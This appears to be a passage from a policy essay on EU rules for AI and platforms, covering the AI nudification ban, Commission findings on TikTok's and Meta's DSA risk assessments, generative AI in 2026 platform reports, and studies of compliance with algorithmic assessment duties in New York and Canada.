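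This means a provider does not have to estimate how many users will try to make images that undress somebody, or argue about whether the risk is medium or high. If such images are foreseeable, it needs safeguards that work. Under a recital in the amending law, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. Another recital makes testing easier by naming red-teaming as a legitimate activity that the ban on child abuse material should not prevent where national law allows a defence.

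The ban is narrower than its nickname suggests. For images of adults, it covers depictions of intimate parts and sexually explicit activities, and the recitals exclude realistic, partially nude images that show neither. Many of the images that caused the outrage showed people in bikinis. A provider whose tool made only such images might not breach the ban, although the images could still violate people's rights and break other laws.

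National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* adds that individuals can complain to the authorities or go directly to court. On the ban's first day, the Commission also used the DSA to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta whether they had properly assessed the risk that their services help people find such apps.

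Critics disagree about whether the EU needed another rule. The *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, criticises lawmakers for rushing the ban through the wrong procedure and for still letting companies export AI systems that are prohibited in the EU. Vergnolle questions whether adding provisions is better than vigorously enforcing the existing ones. The ban does fill a gap, because most nudify apps are far too small for the DSA's assessment duties. But the earlier law already required a platform as large as X to carry out an assessment and have effective safeguards, so for such a platform a second prohibition will make a difference only if it is enforced faster.

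### How the Commission judges an assessment

Two recent cases against other platforms show what the Commission expects of an assessment. Its findings in both are preliminary, so the companies can still reply before it decides. The cases concern feeds and advertisements rather than chatbots, but the faults it found could occur in an assessment of any AI system.

The first case concerns TikTok's "For You" feed, which chooses videos for people based on their past behaviour. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, published on 6 November 2026, the European Commission objected to "rabbit holes", in which somebody who watches videos about sadness or body image receives more and more of them. It preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed or mitigated this effect. TikTok disputes the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches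 DSA, EU Finds* (2026). In February, the Commission had made a similar finding about features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026).

In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) compared the finding with TikTok's own 2025 assessment. TikTok had identified the problem and acknowledged that repeated exposure could harm people even if each video followed its rules. But it gave a single set of ratings to a broad category, "Online Engagement Risks", which also covers dangerous challenges and social comparison. It rated the category's severity medium-high, its probability likely, and the risk remaining after safeguards medium. These ratings don't show how serious TikTok thought the rabbit holes were, or whether it considered them worse for minors.

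Isola also found that TikTok's evidence for the medium rating could not show whether its main safeguard works. The safeguard is software that avoids showing people a series of similar videos, and it deals with videos that do not break TikTok's rules. The evidence TikTok cited was the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges.

The case against Meta concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026), the European Commission says that Meta did not properly assess how severe and probable the risk was, and that it paid too little attention to tactics scammers used repeatedly, such as AI-generated videos in which a public figure appears to have made a fortune by investing. The Commission noted that the risk had remained largely unchanged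 over Meta's first four annual assessments, which suggested that the company had not learned from experience. The Commission also relied on complaints passed on by the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators, and on evidence from outside the company.

The city office could make the same mistakes in its FRIA:

| Fault | Platform | How it might look in the city's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis of how the harm comes about | TikTok and Meta | "Risk of discrimination", without saying what the tool might do to whom |
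| One rating for several different harms | TikTok | "Effects on applicants: medium" |
| Evidence about something else | TikTok | Average accuracy as proof that the tool treats disabled applicants well |
| The same risk year after year | Meta | Last year's table with a new date, although complaints have continued |

The second and third faults come from Isola's analysis, not from the Commission's published summary. An assessor can avoid all four faults without knowing the exact likelihood of any harm. The Commission objected that the companies had not looked closely enough at something they already knew about, which is fairer than judging them by whether their predictions came true.

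### Generative AI in the 2026 reports

According to Scott and Jahangir, most companies called generative AI an emerging threat in their 2025 assessments, but in 2026 they consider it in connection with every kind of harm. Google added risks from people turning to AI when they think about suicide or self-harm, and from unhealthy relationships with chatbots. The online marketplace AliExpress wrote that AI had made fake reviews harder to detect. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically, but did not make clear what share of the platform's AI-generated videos this was.

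These additions are a good sign, because once a company names a risk, others can ask about it the following year. But the additions don't show that users are safer. Companies may also be more comfortable describing how outsiders use AI against them than examining their own AI products, as X's assessment illustrates.

Companies that offer chatbots directly will now have to examine their own products as well. In August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox, bringing the number of designated services to 28, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*. The duties start four months after designation, so OpenAI's first assessment of ChatGPT is due this December. The designation partly closes a gap in the AI Act, which rarely requires a FRIA for everyday use of general chatbots. Chatbots with fewer users in the EU remain outside these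 rules.

### Whether organisations obey and whether it changes anything

The best-known study of compliance, *Null Compliance* (2024), examines a New York City law enforced since July 2023. The law requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates. Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search for these documents as a job applicant would. Among 391 employers, the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

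The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools do. An employer without a published audit may use no such tool, may have concluded that the law does not apply, or may be ignoring it. Outsiders cannot tell which, so the law is very hard to enforce. The EU's filter for high-risk systems could cause the same problem.

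A later audit by the New York State Comptroller, *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), suggests that the city's consumer protection department did not look thoroughly for violations. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had also relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. So few complaints are to be expected, because candidates seldom know that software has rejected them.

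In Canada, federal departments must publish their Algorithmic Impact Assessments. A register compiled by Joanna Redden of Western University listed about 300 automated tools that Canadian government bodies had used or tried by 2024, when the government had published only about 20 assessments. The gap overstates non-compliance, because many of the tools do not make or support decisions about individuals and some are older than the rule. But as in New York, the public cannot easily find out which tools should have had an assessment.

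There is much less evidence on whether these documents change decisions than on whether organisations produce them. Amsterdam's written assessments let its welfare experiment continue, and the city later ended it because of the results of a live pilot. Pornhub kept its policy despite two negative audits. Researchers would ideally compare similar organisations with and without a duty to assess, but nobody seems to have done this for fundamental rights. Projects that an assessment stopped early are also hard to find, because organisations rarely announce systems they decided not to use.

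### Paperwork or evidence

Critics say that assessment duties mostly produce paperwork. X's conduct supports their case, because the company filed its annual reports, rated the spread of child abuse material as low risk, and then launched a tool that produced such material. A company can complete an assessment without learning anything, and the staff who write it could have spent the time testing the product. The burden is heaviest for small organisations, since a form that a large platform can complete with little effort may take a town's only data protection officer several weeks.

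The defence of written assessments is that they commit a company to a position that others can later check. X had to state in a public document that it considered the risk low, so outsiders know its position. Isola could show that TikTok's evidence did not fit its safeguard because TikTok had to publish both. The Commission could compare four of Meta's assessments and see that little had changed. Without these records, each company could have claimed that it had studied the problem carefully.

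The defence is right that the records are valuable, but they have mostly helped to establish responsibility after the harm. X's assessments did not protect the children in Grok's images, who are still waiting for the Commission's decision almost a year later. Companies may also respond to such cases by writing vaguer assessments. Regulators can discourage this by treating a vague assessment as a breach in itself, as the Commission has begun to do with TikTok and Meta.

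Article 27 of the AI Act requires neither an independent audit nor publication of the full assessment. The city office could still publish its FRIA, including how many omitted disabilities it expects and how many would lead the office to switch off the ranking. An advice centre with fifty clients could then compare those numbers with what it sees in their cases, without waiting for a regulator.
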